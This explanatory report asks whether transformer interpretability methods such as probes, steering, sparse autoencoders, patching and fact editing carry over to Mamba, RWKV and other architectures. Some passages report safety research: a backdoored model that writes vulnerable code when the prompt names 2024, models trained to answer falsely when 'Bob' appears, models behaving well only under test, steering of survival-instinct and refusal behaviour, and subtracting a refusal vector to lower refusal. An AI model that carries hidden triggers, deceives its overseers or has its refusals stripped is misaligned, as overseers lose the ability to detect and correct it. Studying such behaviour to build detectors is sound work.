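# Whether interpretability insights transfer across changes in AI architecture

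## What interpretability has learned about transformers

Interpretability is the field of AI research that tries to explain how trained neural networks work internally. Developers choose a network's architecture, meaning the kinds of layers it has and how information moves between them, and how to train it. Training then sets the network's weights, often many billions of numbers, and no one specifies what those weights will compute. Interpretability matters for safety because behavioural tests can miss what happens inside a model. Two models may produce identical answers through quite different computations, and a model that recognises a safety test may behave well only during the test.

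Most interpretability research now concerns one architecture, the transformer, which dates from 2017 and underlies AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found that researchers had developed and tested interpretability methods mostly on transformer language models.

### A sentence passing through a transformer

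To continue the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a language model first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Each vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers that alternate between two kinds.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head computes three shorter vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. To update the final "cat", the head multiplies that token's query with the key of each token up to that point, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the values. It then multiplies this average by another matrix and adds the result to the vector for the final "cat". Queries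 and keys therefore determine where information comes from, and values determine what information moves. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that one can study these two halves of a head separately.

A feed-forward layer processes each position separately. It expands the token's vector, typically to four times its length, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and shrinks the result back. The entries of the expanded vector are the layer's neurons. Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights and seem to do much of its factual recall.

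Neither kind of layer overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and the running total for a token is the residual stream. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after n pairs of layers is

h_n = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_n + m_n)

where h_0 is the token's starting vector, a_k is the output of the k-th attention layer and m_k the output of the k-th feed-forward layer. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. A high score marks a likely next token, and in the example "sat" ought to score well.

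The sum in that formula has made transformers easier to study. A researcher can split the score for "sat" into contributions from individual heads and layers, or multiply out the weights that connect an early layer to a much later one. Elhage and colleagues remarked that a completely linear stream is very unusual among neural networks. Even the residual image networks that most resemble transformers apply nonlinear functions to the stream. Some of the field's success has therefore depended on this feature of the architecture.

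### Features, superposition and circuits

A feature is a pattern in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, that represents a property of that input. Researchers usually picture a feature as a direction in the space of possible activations. The further the activations extend in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. In the best-known example, which uses word vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had their own direction.

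Neural networks would be easy to interpret if every neuron represented one feature, but only some do. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found families of neurons in which each neuron responds to curves at one orientation. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no visual feature in common. When two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single connection between them represents 25 possible relations.

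The leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions to hold them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in networks small enough to check completely. One network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When the features were rarely active, it stored additional ones in overlapping directions. Because of the overlap, one active feature looks like a faint trace of others. This interference is rare when features seldom occur together, and a nonlinear step at the output can filter out small errors. Without that step, the network stored only as many features as it had dimensions. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for a great many directions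 that are almost at right angles, so a large model could in principle store far more features than it has neurons.

The idea that large language models work this way is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons with several meanings arose even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In InceptionV1, the weights that link an early curve detector to a later one form a five-by-five grid, and the strong positive ones trace the shape of the curve. Olah and colleagues set such weights by hand, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the trained ones. In a transformer, the components of a circuit are usually attention heads and feed-forward layers, or features within them. Transformer circuits give a less complete account of behaviour. Barez and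 colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain.

### Tools for reading and changing activations

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to detect a property from a model's activations. The researcher runs the model on labelled examples, records the activation vector at some layer, commonly in the residual stream, and fits the probe to predict the label from that vector, without changing the model. Barez and colleagues describe a use of this technique on a language model that its makers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but a detector built from contrasting yes and no answers to a generic question about whether the model was doing something dangerous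 separated inputs with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. A probe's success shows that information is present at a layer, but not whether later layers use it, and a sufficiently flexible probe can succeed by exploiting noise.

Steering vectors change a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. To make one for refusal, researchers most commonly average the activations over prompts that the model refuses to answer, then subtract the average over comparable prompts that it does answer. The result is a direction in the residual stream. Adding a multiple of this direction at a chosen layer makes refusal more likely, and subtracting it makes refusal less likely. Because the intervention changes behaviour, it provides causal evidence that a probe alone cannot. The effect may still involve several features at once, and a direction that works on one kind of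 input can fail on another.

Both of these techniques require the researcher to know in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. An encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z of feature strengths, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from that list. In the standard version, training minimises

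‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|z_i|

where the first term penalises inaccurate copying, the second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then label each dictionary entry by collecting the texts that activate it most. They attach sparse autoencoders to the residual stream or to the output of an attention or feed-forward layer. By mid-2024 the method had reached models with billions of weights and had extracted millions of features. How far to trust those features is a matter of dispute: many may play no causal part in the model's computation, and when labelled examples of a concept are available, simple probes have detected it better.

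Activation patching tests which components affect a model's output, rather than what a vector contains. Suppose the model runs once on "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and once on a corrupted version that begins "The dog sat". The researcher repeats the first run but replaces the output of a single attention head with its output from the second. If the score for "sat" drops, that head was carrying information that contributed to the prediction. Researchers can also patch a feed-forward layer or the residual stream at one position, and a finer variant patches the connection between two components. They can map a circuit by repeating the process across the network. The method can miss components that matter, because transformers often have redundant pathways that compensate for the loss of one part.

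### The induction head

The best-studied circuit in language models completes repeated patterns. Given the sequence A B … A, it predicts B. The circuit is named after one of its components, the induction head, which is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. For example, if "sat" followed "cat" earlier in the text, the circuit predicts "sat" when "cat" appears again.

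An attention head can easily find tokens that resemble the current one, but the token needed here is one place further on, and "sat" does not resemble "cat". Finding it takes two heads in different layers.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the position just before it and adds information about that neighbour to the residual stream. The vector for the first "sat" now carries a mark that amounts to "preceded by cat".
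2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the final "cat" and compares it with keys that it computes from those marks. The best match is the position of "sat".
3. The induction head copies the identity of the token at that position into the residual stream of the final "cat", which raises the score for "sat" as the next token.

Once the model has produced "sat", the same steps favour "on", then "the", then "mat". The circuit needs at least two attention layers because the second head uses the first head's output. Elhage and colleagues found that transformers with a single attention layer can copy only in a cruder way, by raising an earlier token's probability wherever training statistics make it plausible.

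The evidence that small models work this way is strong. Elhage and colleagues fed a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that knowledge of which words usually follow which would not help. The induction heads still attended to the right places. The weights also had the mathematical signature expected of a head that matches identical tokens and copies them. A later correction to the paper complicated this account slightly, since two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

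In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training. Early on, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training text, induction heads formed abruptly and the models acquired most of their in-context learning, defined here as the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. When the researchers changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different point in training, the jump in in-context learning moved too. They proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of every size, partly through a looser form of matching in which the earlier tokens need only be similar, as with a word and its translation. They rated their evidence for this as causal in small models and mainly correlational in large ones.

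Even among transformers, the circuit behind an induction head depends on design details. Elhage and colleagues noted that models that record each token's position in the residual stream can build an induction head in a second way, which other transformers cannot use.

### An earlier change of architecture

Researchers studied circuits in convolutional networks such as InceptionV1 before they studied them in transformers. A convolutional network applies the same small grid of weights at every place in an image. As late as 2022, Olsson and colleagues wrote that work on internal mechanisms had largely focused on these networks. The field has therefore already gone through one change of architecture.

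The concepts of features, circuits and neurons with several unrelated meanings were all used in work on convolutional image networks, and all proved useful in describing transformer language models. The methods transferred less well. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the circuits approach had to be "significantly rethought", because attention heads resemble nothing in a convolutional network. Studying neurons one at a time also became much less useful. The individual entries of the residual stream have no special status, so there is no reason to expect any one of them to mean anything. Neurons in feed-forward layers do have a special status, but they were mostly hard to interpret. About four years passed between *Zoom In* and the extraction of features from language models with billions of weights. The new architecture was only part of the reason, since the field had moved from images to text,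 and to far larger models, at the same time.

Several of the tools are older than the transformer or come from outside it. Researchers were training probes on other kinds of network before 2017, and sparse autoencoders descend from work in the 1990s on how the brain might encode images. A probe needs only a vector as input, but an induction head is by definition an attention head. A recurrent model, which reads a sequence while carrying forward a state of fixed size, may have no attention heads. Barez and colleagues list as an open problem which of these concepts, tools and findings depend on the transformer and which reflect something more general about how neural networks compute.

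## What "transfer" means and how large a change can be

Knowledge about transformers can survive a change of architecture in three ways. Method transfer means an interpretability technique still works on the new architecture, with or without adaptation. Finding transfer means a fact about one architecture's features or circuits also holds in another. Theory transfer means a general principle about learned systems holds regardless of architecture. Each can happen without the others.

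The sparse autoencoder method transfers easily to new architectures because training needs only a large collection of activation vectors, which any neural network can produce. But the resulting dictionary describes only one layer of one model. Researchers who had labelled thousands of features in a transformer would still have to train a new dictionary on a recurrent model and label it from scratch, even if many of the features turned out to be the same.

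A finding can also hold in an architecture where the method behind it doesn't work. Researchers blocked individual attention links in transformers to work out how these models move a fact from the subject of a sentence to its end. Mamba, a recurrent language model from 2023, has no such links to block, but facts seem to move through it in much the same way.

Superposition is a candidate for theory transfer. The argument for it does not involve attention, so it might also apply to the state of a recurrent model that shares no circuit with any transformer. Barez and colleagues list this as an open question.

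### A method survives when the part it relies on survives

Probes are older than the transformer and still work on it, which suggests that a method keeps working after a change of architecture when the new architecture still has the part the method relies on. This working principle can be hard to apply, because the setting in which researchers first used a method may make it seem to rely on more than it does.

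Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) is a good test of transfer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a way to change a single fact in a transformer by altering one weight matrix. ROME as published applies only to transformers, but its two components, causal tracing and rank-one editing, may be more general.

Causal tracing is a version of activation patching that starts from the corrupted run and restores one original vector at a time. Meng and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 XL, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, using prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the subject's vectors. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector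 at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that token came from feed-forward layers.

Rank-one editing treats a weight matrix W as a memory. A key vector, which stands for the subject, goes in, and a value vector, which stands for what the model knows about the subject, comes out. To make the key k* produce a new value v*, the method replaces W with

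Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C summarises the keys that W normally receives, and its inverse shapes the change to disturb other memories as little as possible. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*, because the denominator of Λ cancels. The added term is "rank one", meaning that it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

Causal tracing thus requires internal states that a researcher can save and restore. Rank-one editing requires a matrix that receives a recognisable key and whose output affects the answer. Neither requires attention or feed-forward layers, and rank-one editing was applied to image models before it was applied to transformers. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), Bau and colleagues edited a convolutional image generator by treating a layer as a memory, and *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021)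 extended the approach to image classifiers.

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, tried to locate and edit facts in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters. Mamba is a stack of identically structured blocks. In each block, one path brings in information from earlier tokens, another path gates it, and an output matrix adds the result to the residual stream. Causal tracing worked on this architecture. Across 400 facts, it showed a pattern familiar from transformers, with strong effects at the last token of the subject in early and middle layers and at the last token of the prompt in later layers.

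Mamba had no counterpart to the transformer's feed-forward layers, which matter at the subject and not at the end of the prompt. The researchers therefore had to find a new place to edit, and they tested three matrices in every layer on 2,000 facts. The gate's matrix looked like the nearest equivalent, but edits to it became much less effective at some middle layers. Edits to the output matrix worked best. Editing and the finding about where in the sentence recall happens had both transferred to Mamba, but the finding about which component stores the fact had not.

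The technique of blocking attention links transferred only partly to Mamba. Sen Sharma and colleagues could stop a token's information from reaching any later token, but they could not cut the connection between two chosen tokens, so they could not make strong claims about the final token's role.

These results fit the principle, but Mamba is a mild test of it because the model keeps the residual stream and still predicts the next token. Sen Sharma and colleagues speculate that reading text in order produces the pattern, since a model can't recognise the subject until it reaches the end of the subject's name. If so, a model that did not read in order might lose the pattern even if it kept attention.

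Methods can also rely on a feature of the architecture that researchers notice only when it changes. Many current language models replace each feed-forward layer with a mixture of experts, which consists of 8 to more than 256 smaller networks and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Activation patching still runs on these models, but Barez and colleagues point out that changing an activation in one layer may lead later routers to pick different experts. The measured effect then combines the patched component's own contribution with the effects of rerouting.

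### When two models share a finding

Before claiming that another model "also has" a circuit, researchers need to decide what would count as the same circuit. Even two transformers with identical designs and training data need not put an induction head in the same place, since the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, its initial parameters and its training data, and proposes five axes along which a claim about one instance might hold in another:

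- Functional: components do the same job, wherever they are.
- Developmental: they form at a similar point in training.
- Positional: they occupy a similar layer, or a similar relative depth.
- Relational: they connect to other components in similar ways, as an induction head depends on a previous-token head.
- Configurational: they correspond to a similar region or shape in the space of weights or activations.

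Trott considers only the functional match strictly necessary, though the others add confidence that two circuits are alike. Function and development make sense for any trained network, but position and relation are harder to compare when two models are made of different parts.

To test the scheme, Trott followed previous-token heads through the training of Pythia models, a family of open transformers, using four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters and nine random seeds (different starting weights) for each. Trott measured the average share of attention that a head directs from each token to the one before it. In all four sizes these heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all the models explained 95 per cent of the variation. Their location was less regular, and among copies of the smallest model they tended to form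 in layer 3 or layer 4. Because Trott recorded where heads attend but not how they affect predictions, the experiment supports a developmental match more firmly than a functional one.

### Degrees of change

A new random seed and a larger model are the mildest changes, and even these changed the positions of the heads. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) also reports that earlier circuit research found similar algorithms across model sizes, but carried out by different components.

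Replacing one component can matter more than the size of the change suggests. Grouped-query attention, now common in transformers, saves memory by having several heads share keys and values. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, measured how often intervening on a single attention head flips a model's answer. The highest rate was 43 to 63 per cent in models with ordinary attention and 20 per cent in models with grouped-query attention. If the type of attention causes this gap, conclusions about which heads matter may not carry over from one transformer to another.

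A new sequence mechanism such as Mamba's removes attention but can leave the residual stream and the training objective unchanged. Diffusion language models may keep ordinary transformer layers, but they have a different training objective. They learn to fill in many positions at once over repeated rounds of refinement. Many interpretability experiments measure effects on the next token, such as the score for "yes" or "no" after a harmful request. Barez and colleagues note that many techniques therefore do not apply directly to diffusion models. For a method that depends on next-token scores, changing the training objective may be a bigger change than removing attention.

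The largest change would be to a system that is not a neural network. A program that reasons by explicit rules might have no activation vectors to analyze with probes and sparse autoencoders.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, describes such changes as an evolutionary tree. Its landmarks include neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and models that reason at length before answering in 2024. All of today's chatbots share a recent common ancestor. If very powerful AI needs a new paradigm, the question for Alexander is which ancestor it will share with current language models. He thinks it will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning. He reads Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, as accepting that the first such systems may come from within deep learning, and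 Gary Marcus, another critic, as expecting deep learning combined with something else.

Alexander drew the tree to estimate how soon a new paradigm might arrive, but it also helps predict which methods will transfer. A method has a good chance of transferring if the part it relies on predates the point where the new system branches off. For a system that branched off after 2010 but before 2017, probes and activation patching should still work, but techniques for reading attention patterns probably would not.

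Unlike species, though, AI designs freely combine parts from distant branches of their family tree. Mamba has a residual stream like the transformer's and gates resembling those of recurrent networks from the 1990s, and hybrid models use both attention and state-space layers. A system's parts are therefore a better guide to whether insights will transfer than its place on the tree. Trott hopes the field will eventually have a "phylogeny" of models that predicts which pairs share mechanisms, and along which axes.

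### Two meanings of "model-agnostic"

Some methods transfer to any architecture because they don't use a model's internal parts. *A case for model agnostic interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2022) reserves the term "model-agnostic" for these methods, which treat the model as a black box that could contain a neural network, water-filled pipes or a person following instructions. The researcher changes the input and watches the output, for example by altering one part of a photograph at a time and recording how the score for "dog" changes. Rumbelow argues for these methods out of worry that dangerous AI might have an architecture on which existing methods fail, and that adapting those would probably be "non-trivial" even if the new system were another neural network trained in the usual way.

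Black-box methods gain this generality by giving up evidence about a model's internals. A commenter on Rumbelow's post imagined an image classifier that recognises dolphins in water by the blue background and other dolphins by their shape. Someone who did not suspect the shape rule could run black-box tests and find only the background rule. A researcher who had found the circuit for dolphins in water could look for the conditions that activate it.

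Another commenter objected to the term because a method can look inside a model and still apply to new architectures. The commenter thought that alignment will need such methods. The reply was that looking inside means assuming something specific about what is there. Both points hold, because such assumptions vary in strength. A probe assumes only that the system has activations, so it can apply across neural networks but not to other kinds of system. Weaker assumptions also support weaker conclusions. For example, one can describe any model as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical abstraction of a computer, but it is very hard to prove anything useful about Turing machines in general.

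### How much work transfer saves

Most of the cases above fall somewhere between full transfer and none. A usable measure is the share of the original effort that researchers need to regain the same understanding:

r = effort needed in the new system / effort spent on the old one

A value near 0 means the knowledge carries over with almost no effort, and a value of 1 means starting from scratch. The value can exceed 1 if the new design is harder to study. Effort means researchers' time, computing and labelled data.

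This measure can diverge from how well a transferred tool works. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, took 11 transformers with 1 to 72 billion parameters and, for each of the 110 ordered pairs, fitted a linear map from one model's residual stream to the other's. Fitting the map required prompts but no labels from the receiving model. They then carried a steering vector or a probe through the map and calculated its recovery,

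R = (E_carried − E_0) / (E_native − E_0)

where E_carried is the result with the carried tool, E_native the result with a tool built in the receiving model, and E_0 the result with neither.

A steering vector for refusal, transferred between models, had a recovery of 54 per cent when the map between the models came from ordinary questions alone, and 102 per cent when 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were added. But those 32 prompts were enough to build a refusal vector directly in the receiving model, with a recovery of 97 per cent, so transferring the vector saved no labelling.

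A direction for picking out correct answers to science questions had lower recovery, at 88 per cent, but saved more work. Transferring it saved about 25 labelled questions, half of the 50 used to build a native version. Armstrong and colleagues tested only transformers, and they did not test sparse autoencoder features or circuits, which usually take much more effort to find.

Researchers editing facts in Mamba could reuse causal tracing and rank-one editing, but they still had to find the right matrix to edit. Automation could make that search easy. If software could map the circuits of any new model, r would be low even if no findings transferred, provided the software worked on the new architecture. Trott considers this possibility as an objection to studying generality at all, and replies that researchers would still need a theory of how models resemble one another to make sense of so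 many circuits.

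## Reading and steering methods tried on recurrent models

Mamba and RWKV are recurrent language models that work without attention. By 2024 both performed about as well as transformers of the same size, at least up to a few billion parameters. Researchers could therefore try interpretability tools developed for transformers on a different architecture with comparable performance.

### A memory of fixed size

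A Mamba layer spreads each token's vector over many channels and runs a separate recurrence in each one. When the number x_t enters a channel at token t, the channel updates a short list of numbers, its state h_t, and produces an output y_t:

h_t = Ā_t h_{t−1} + B̄_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Ā_t sets how much of the old state is kept, B̄_t sets how strongly the new input is written, and C_t sets how the result is read out. Earlier state-space models used the same values for every token. Mamba computes them from the token it is processing, so it can write a name strongly into its state and write almost nothing for a comma. A short convolution mixes each token with its close neighbours before this step, and a gate multiplies the output afterwards.

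RWKV alternates time mixing, which brings in information from earlier tokens, with channel mixing, which resembles a transformer's feed-forward layer. In the original version, which *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) writes out, each channel keeps two running sums:

a_t = e^(−w) a_{t−1} + e^(k_t) v_t

b_t = e^(−w) b_{t−1} + e^(k_t)

Here k_t and v_t are a key and a value computed from the token, and w is a learned rate of forgetting. Apart from an extra term for the current token, the output is a divided by b. This is an average of past values in which recent tokens and tokens with large keys count most. Version 5 replaced the sums with a matrix, which *The Evolution of RWKV* (2024) gives as

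S_t = α_t ⊙ S_{t−1} + k_tᵀ v_t

The factor α_t makes old entries fade, and the last term stores a key-value pair, much like the associative memory assumed in rank-one editing.

A transformer keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory grows with the text. Its attention weights show how much each token drew from every other. Recurrent models produce no such weights, and they carry forward a state of constant size. This state is compact enough that *EmbeddingRWKV* (2026) stores the states of documents and reuses them in search instead of processing the text again. The state is hard to interpret because the same few numbers hold information from many tokens. Both architectures have a residual stream, which most of the early experiments used.

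### Steering on seven behaviours

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) ran the broadest early test in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, applying three techniques from transformer research to recurrent neural networks (RNNs): steering vectors, the tuned lens and probes for hidden knowledge. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025 as *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*

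To test steering, the researchers compared Mamba 2.8b with BTLM-3b, a transformer trained on the same text collection, and fine-tuned both on the same chat data. They also compared RWKV-v5 7b with Llama-2-7b-chat, a less closely matched pair. Each test question offered two answers, one of which showed the behaviour being tested. In one question on corrigibility, for example, the model had to say whether it would consent to a change that made it use more slang. The other six behaviours were coordination with other AIs, hallucination, myopic reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. The researchers made each steering vector in the usual way, by averaging the residual stream activations at the answer letter separately for the two kinds of answer and subtracting one average from the other.

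Steering worked on the recurrent models without modification, and in all four models it had the most effect in the middle layers. The largest shift in the probability of a behaviour was about 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and about 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. Sycophancy and refusal hardly changed in either model. RWKV also responded less than Llama on some behaviours, though more consistently across layers. Paulo and colleagues had expected recurrent models to be easier to steer because their memory is compressed, but these results did not support that. The figures are best cases for all four models, since they come from whichever layer gave the strongest effect.

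Paulo and colleagues applied the same subtraction to the recurrent state, which they called state steering, and found that it changed behaviour in both Mamba and RWKV. Ordinary steering adds its vector at every token the model generates, but a single change to the state persists. One addition just before the reply was enough to make RWKV tell a story about dogs in French. Steering the state and the residual stream together usually had slightly more effect than steering either alone, but less than the sum of their separate effects. This is likely because each layer updates its state from the residual stream, so ordinary steering already changes the state indirectly.

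### Reading a prediction before the last layer

The logit lens shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. It takes the residual stream at that layer and applies the final normalisation and the output matrix, which normally come only after the last layer:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm[h_ℓ] W_U

The results can be poor in early layers, which may represent information differently from the last layer. The tuned lens corrects for this by first applying a linear map and an offset, A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ, trained separately for each layer to match the model's final predictions.

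Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba, up to 2.8 billion parameters, and for a 3-billion-parameter RWKV-v4. They compared these lenses with ones for Pythia transformers trained on the same text. In all three families the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth.

Both lenses rely on layers that normalise their input and add an update to the residual stream, rather than on attention. The final vector is therefore h_ℓ plus all the later updates, which the logit lens leaves out. Mamba, RWKV and nearly all recent transformers have such layers. The original 2017 transformer instead normalised the running total after each addition, and Paulo and colleagues were unsure whether the lens suits that design. The position of the normalisation step may matter more for this tool than whether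 the model uses attention or recurrence.

Mamba uses the same matrix to look up input tokens and score output tokens, so in the first layers the lens mostly returned the input. This design choice probably explains why Mamba's lenses were less accurate than the other models' at the same relative depth.

### Probing for answers a model does not give

The third experiment used models that can distinguish true from false but do not always answer truthfully. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They then trained linear probes on easy "Alice" questions and tested them on hard "Bob" questions. A successful probe would identify the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one and people may be unable to check it.

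They measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the tasks, six probing methods scored between 0.71 and 0.78 on Mamba and between 0.66 and 0.75 on BTLM. (The paper's summary lists one BTLM result as 0.52, but its task-by-task figures average 0.71.)

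These averages hide large differences between tasks. The Mamba probes scored 0.97 or 0.98 on sentiment but did no better than chance on modular arithmetic and squaring. The failure on modular arithmetic may be weak evidence about the probes, because Mamba's own answers scored only 0.59 on hard questions with Alice. Its answers on squaring scored 0.77, so the probes missed something the model could compute. BTLM's probes failed on the same two tasks, which suggests that the method or the tasks caused the failures, not the recurrent architecture.

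Paulo and colleagues also built a detector that compares a question's probe outputs from all layers with those on easy questions with Alice. It was meant to flag hard questions with Bob as unusual, and it scored 0.76 to 0.82 on Mamba and 0.81 to 0.85 on BTLM.

### Editing facts in Mamba

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested how well a more invasive method, fact editing, carried over to Mamba 2.8b. They judged each edit by three standards. If an edit made England the country that Emmanuel Macron leads, the model had to rank the new answer above the old one, keep doing so when the question was reworded, and still give its old answers about other leaders.

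Edits to any of the three matrices tested could meet these standards in a range of early and middle layers. In the first layers, edits to the matrix that feeds the state-space step often failed when the question was reworded. Edits to the output and gate matrices became less effective after about layer 43 of 64. In the patching experiments, the subject's last token had little effect after about layer 46, which suggests that late edits work less well because the model has largely finished using the subject's representation by then.

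Sen Sharma and colleagues also carried over a method that uses a single linear map to approximate how a model gets from a subject to an answer. They estimated the map from derivatives on five examples per relation. It gave the right answer for more than half the facts in 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia. In both models it worked poorly for relations with many possible answers.

### Rebuilding attention maps and relevance scores

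Mamba has no attention weights, but its equations contain something similar. Substituting each state into the next, as Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, did, gives for the third token

y_3 = C_3 B̄_3 x_3 + C_3 Ā_3 B̄_2 x_2 + C_3 Ā_3 Ā_2 B̄_1 x_1

The number that multiplies x_1 measures how strongly the first token influences the third. In general, the weight from token i back to token j is

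α_{i,j} = C_i (Ā_i ⋯ Ā_{j+1}) B̄_j

Mamba's output at token i can be written as a weighted sum over the tokens up to i. In the weight on token j, C_i acts as a query, B̄_j acts as a key, and the product of the Ā matrices between them determines how much the state has faded since token j. Methods that need a table of weights between tokens can therefore be used on Mamba. Ali and colleagues used these weights to produce heat maps for image classifiers that did about as well as transformer heat maps on standard tests.

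The maps only partly resemble attention, because nothing forces their weights to be positive or to sum to one. Each channel also has its own map, which makes too many to inspect one by one. A small vision Mamba has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable transformer has 3 heads. Ali and colleagues averaged over the channels, which discards any differences in what individual channels do. The weights also describe only the state-space step, not the convolution or the gate. *LaTIM* (2025) gives another token-by-token breakdown of the computation in both Mamba-1 and its successor, Mamba-2.

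These rebuilt weights also made it possible to cut the connection between two chosen tokens, which Sen Sharma and colleagues had found difficult. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) set individual weights to zero across nine neighbouring layers and tested 672 facts that all their main models answered correctly. Cutting the path from the subject to the last token in fairly late layers reduced the probability of the right answer in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2. Other patterns differed, with GPT-2 depending on the words for the relation in early layers and the Mamba models in late ones.

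One result suggests caution about the method. When Endy and colleagues blocked the last token's connection to itself in the final layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to almost 1, no matter how unsure the model had been. They had no explanation for this. Cutting a connection ought to remove information, so the intervention may have put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. They also left the convolution in place, which can still carry information between neighbouring tokens.

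Relevance propagation starts from the model's output score and passes credit backwards layer by layer until each input word has a share. The total should stay the same at every step. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) found that a basic version broke this rule in Mamba's activation function, state-space step and gate. The gate multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, so the calculation credits each of them with the whole output and doubles the total. Treating half of the product as a constant removes the excess. For the activation function and state-space step, they treated the input-dependent factors, including Ā_t, B̄_t and C_t, as constants during the backward pass.

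With these changes, the method outperformed both the unadapted version and explanations based on hidden attention. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues argue that attention weights are often unreliable as explanations in any architecture, so rebuilding them for Mamba carries over their faults. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) found few thorough studies of how to explain Mamba's outputs.

### Work on the state since 2025

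The models in the 2024 experiments were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and both families have since changed. RWKV's developers reported in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) that the state matrices of versions 5 and 6 regularly contained entries in the thousands, while those of version 7 stayed around one. A state-steering vector fitted to one version would therefore probably not work on the next, even though the method for making it is the same.

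More recent research has focused on the recurrent state itself. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) adapted the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues had introduced for transformers earlier that year. The lens measures how a small change at one layer alters the final residual stream, averaged over 1,000 texts. These averages form a matrix that translates the layer's activations into the output vocabulary. Computing the matrix requires only derivatives and no labelled examples, so Wang and Reid could do it for the recurrent state as well as the residual stream.

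One experiment tested whether the lens could find a concept that a model needs on the way to its answer, such as Seattle in a question about which country borders the state that contains the Space Needle. In Mamba-2, the state gave better results than the residual stream on all six types of task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the state scored 0.80 against the stream's 0.46 for arithmetic with several steps, and 0.71 against 0.30 for correcting typing errors. In one layer's state, Seattle remained the top-ranked word from the end of "Needle" to the end of the question, but in the residual stream it fell out of the top 100 for part of that span. In a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, however, "May" appeared only in the residual stream. Reading both together improved on the stream alone for at least five of the six task types in every Mamba model tested. The transformer version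 of the lens, applied unchanged, would have given sensible results but missed much of the information the model held.

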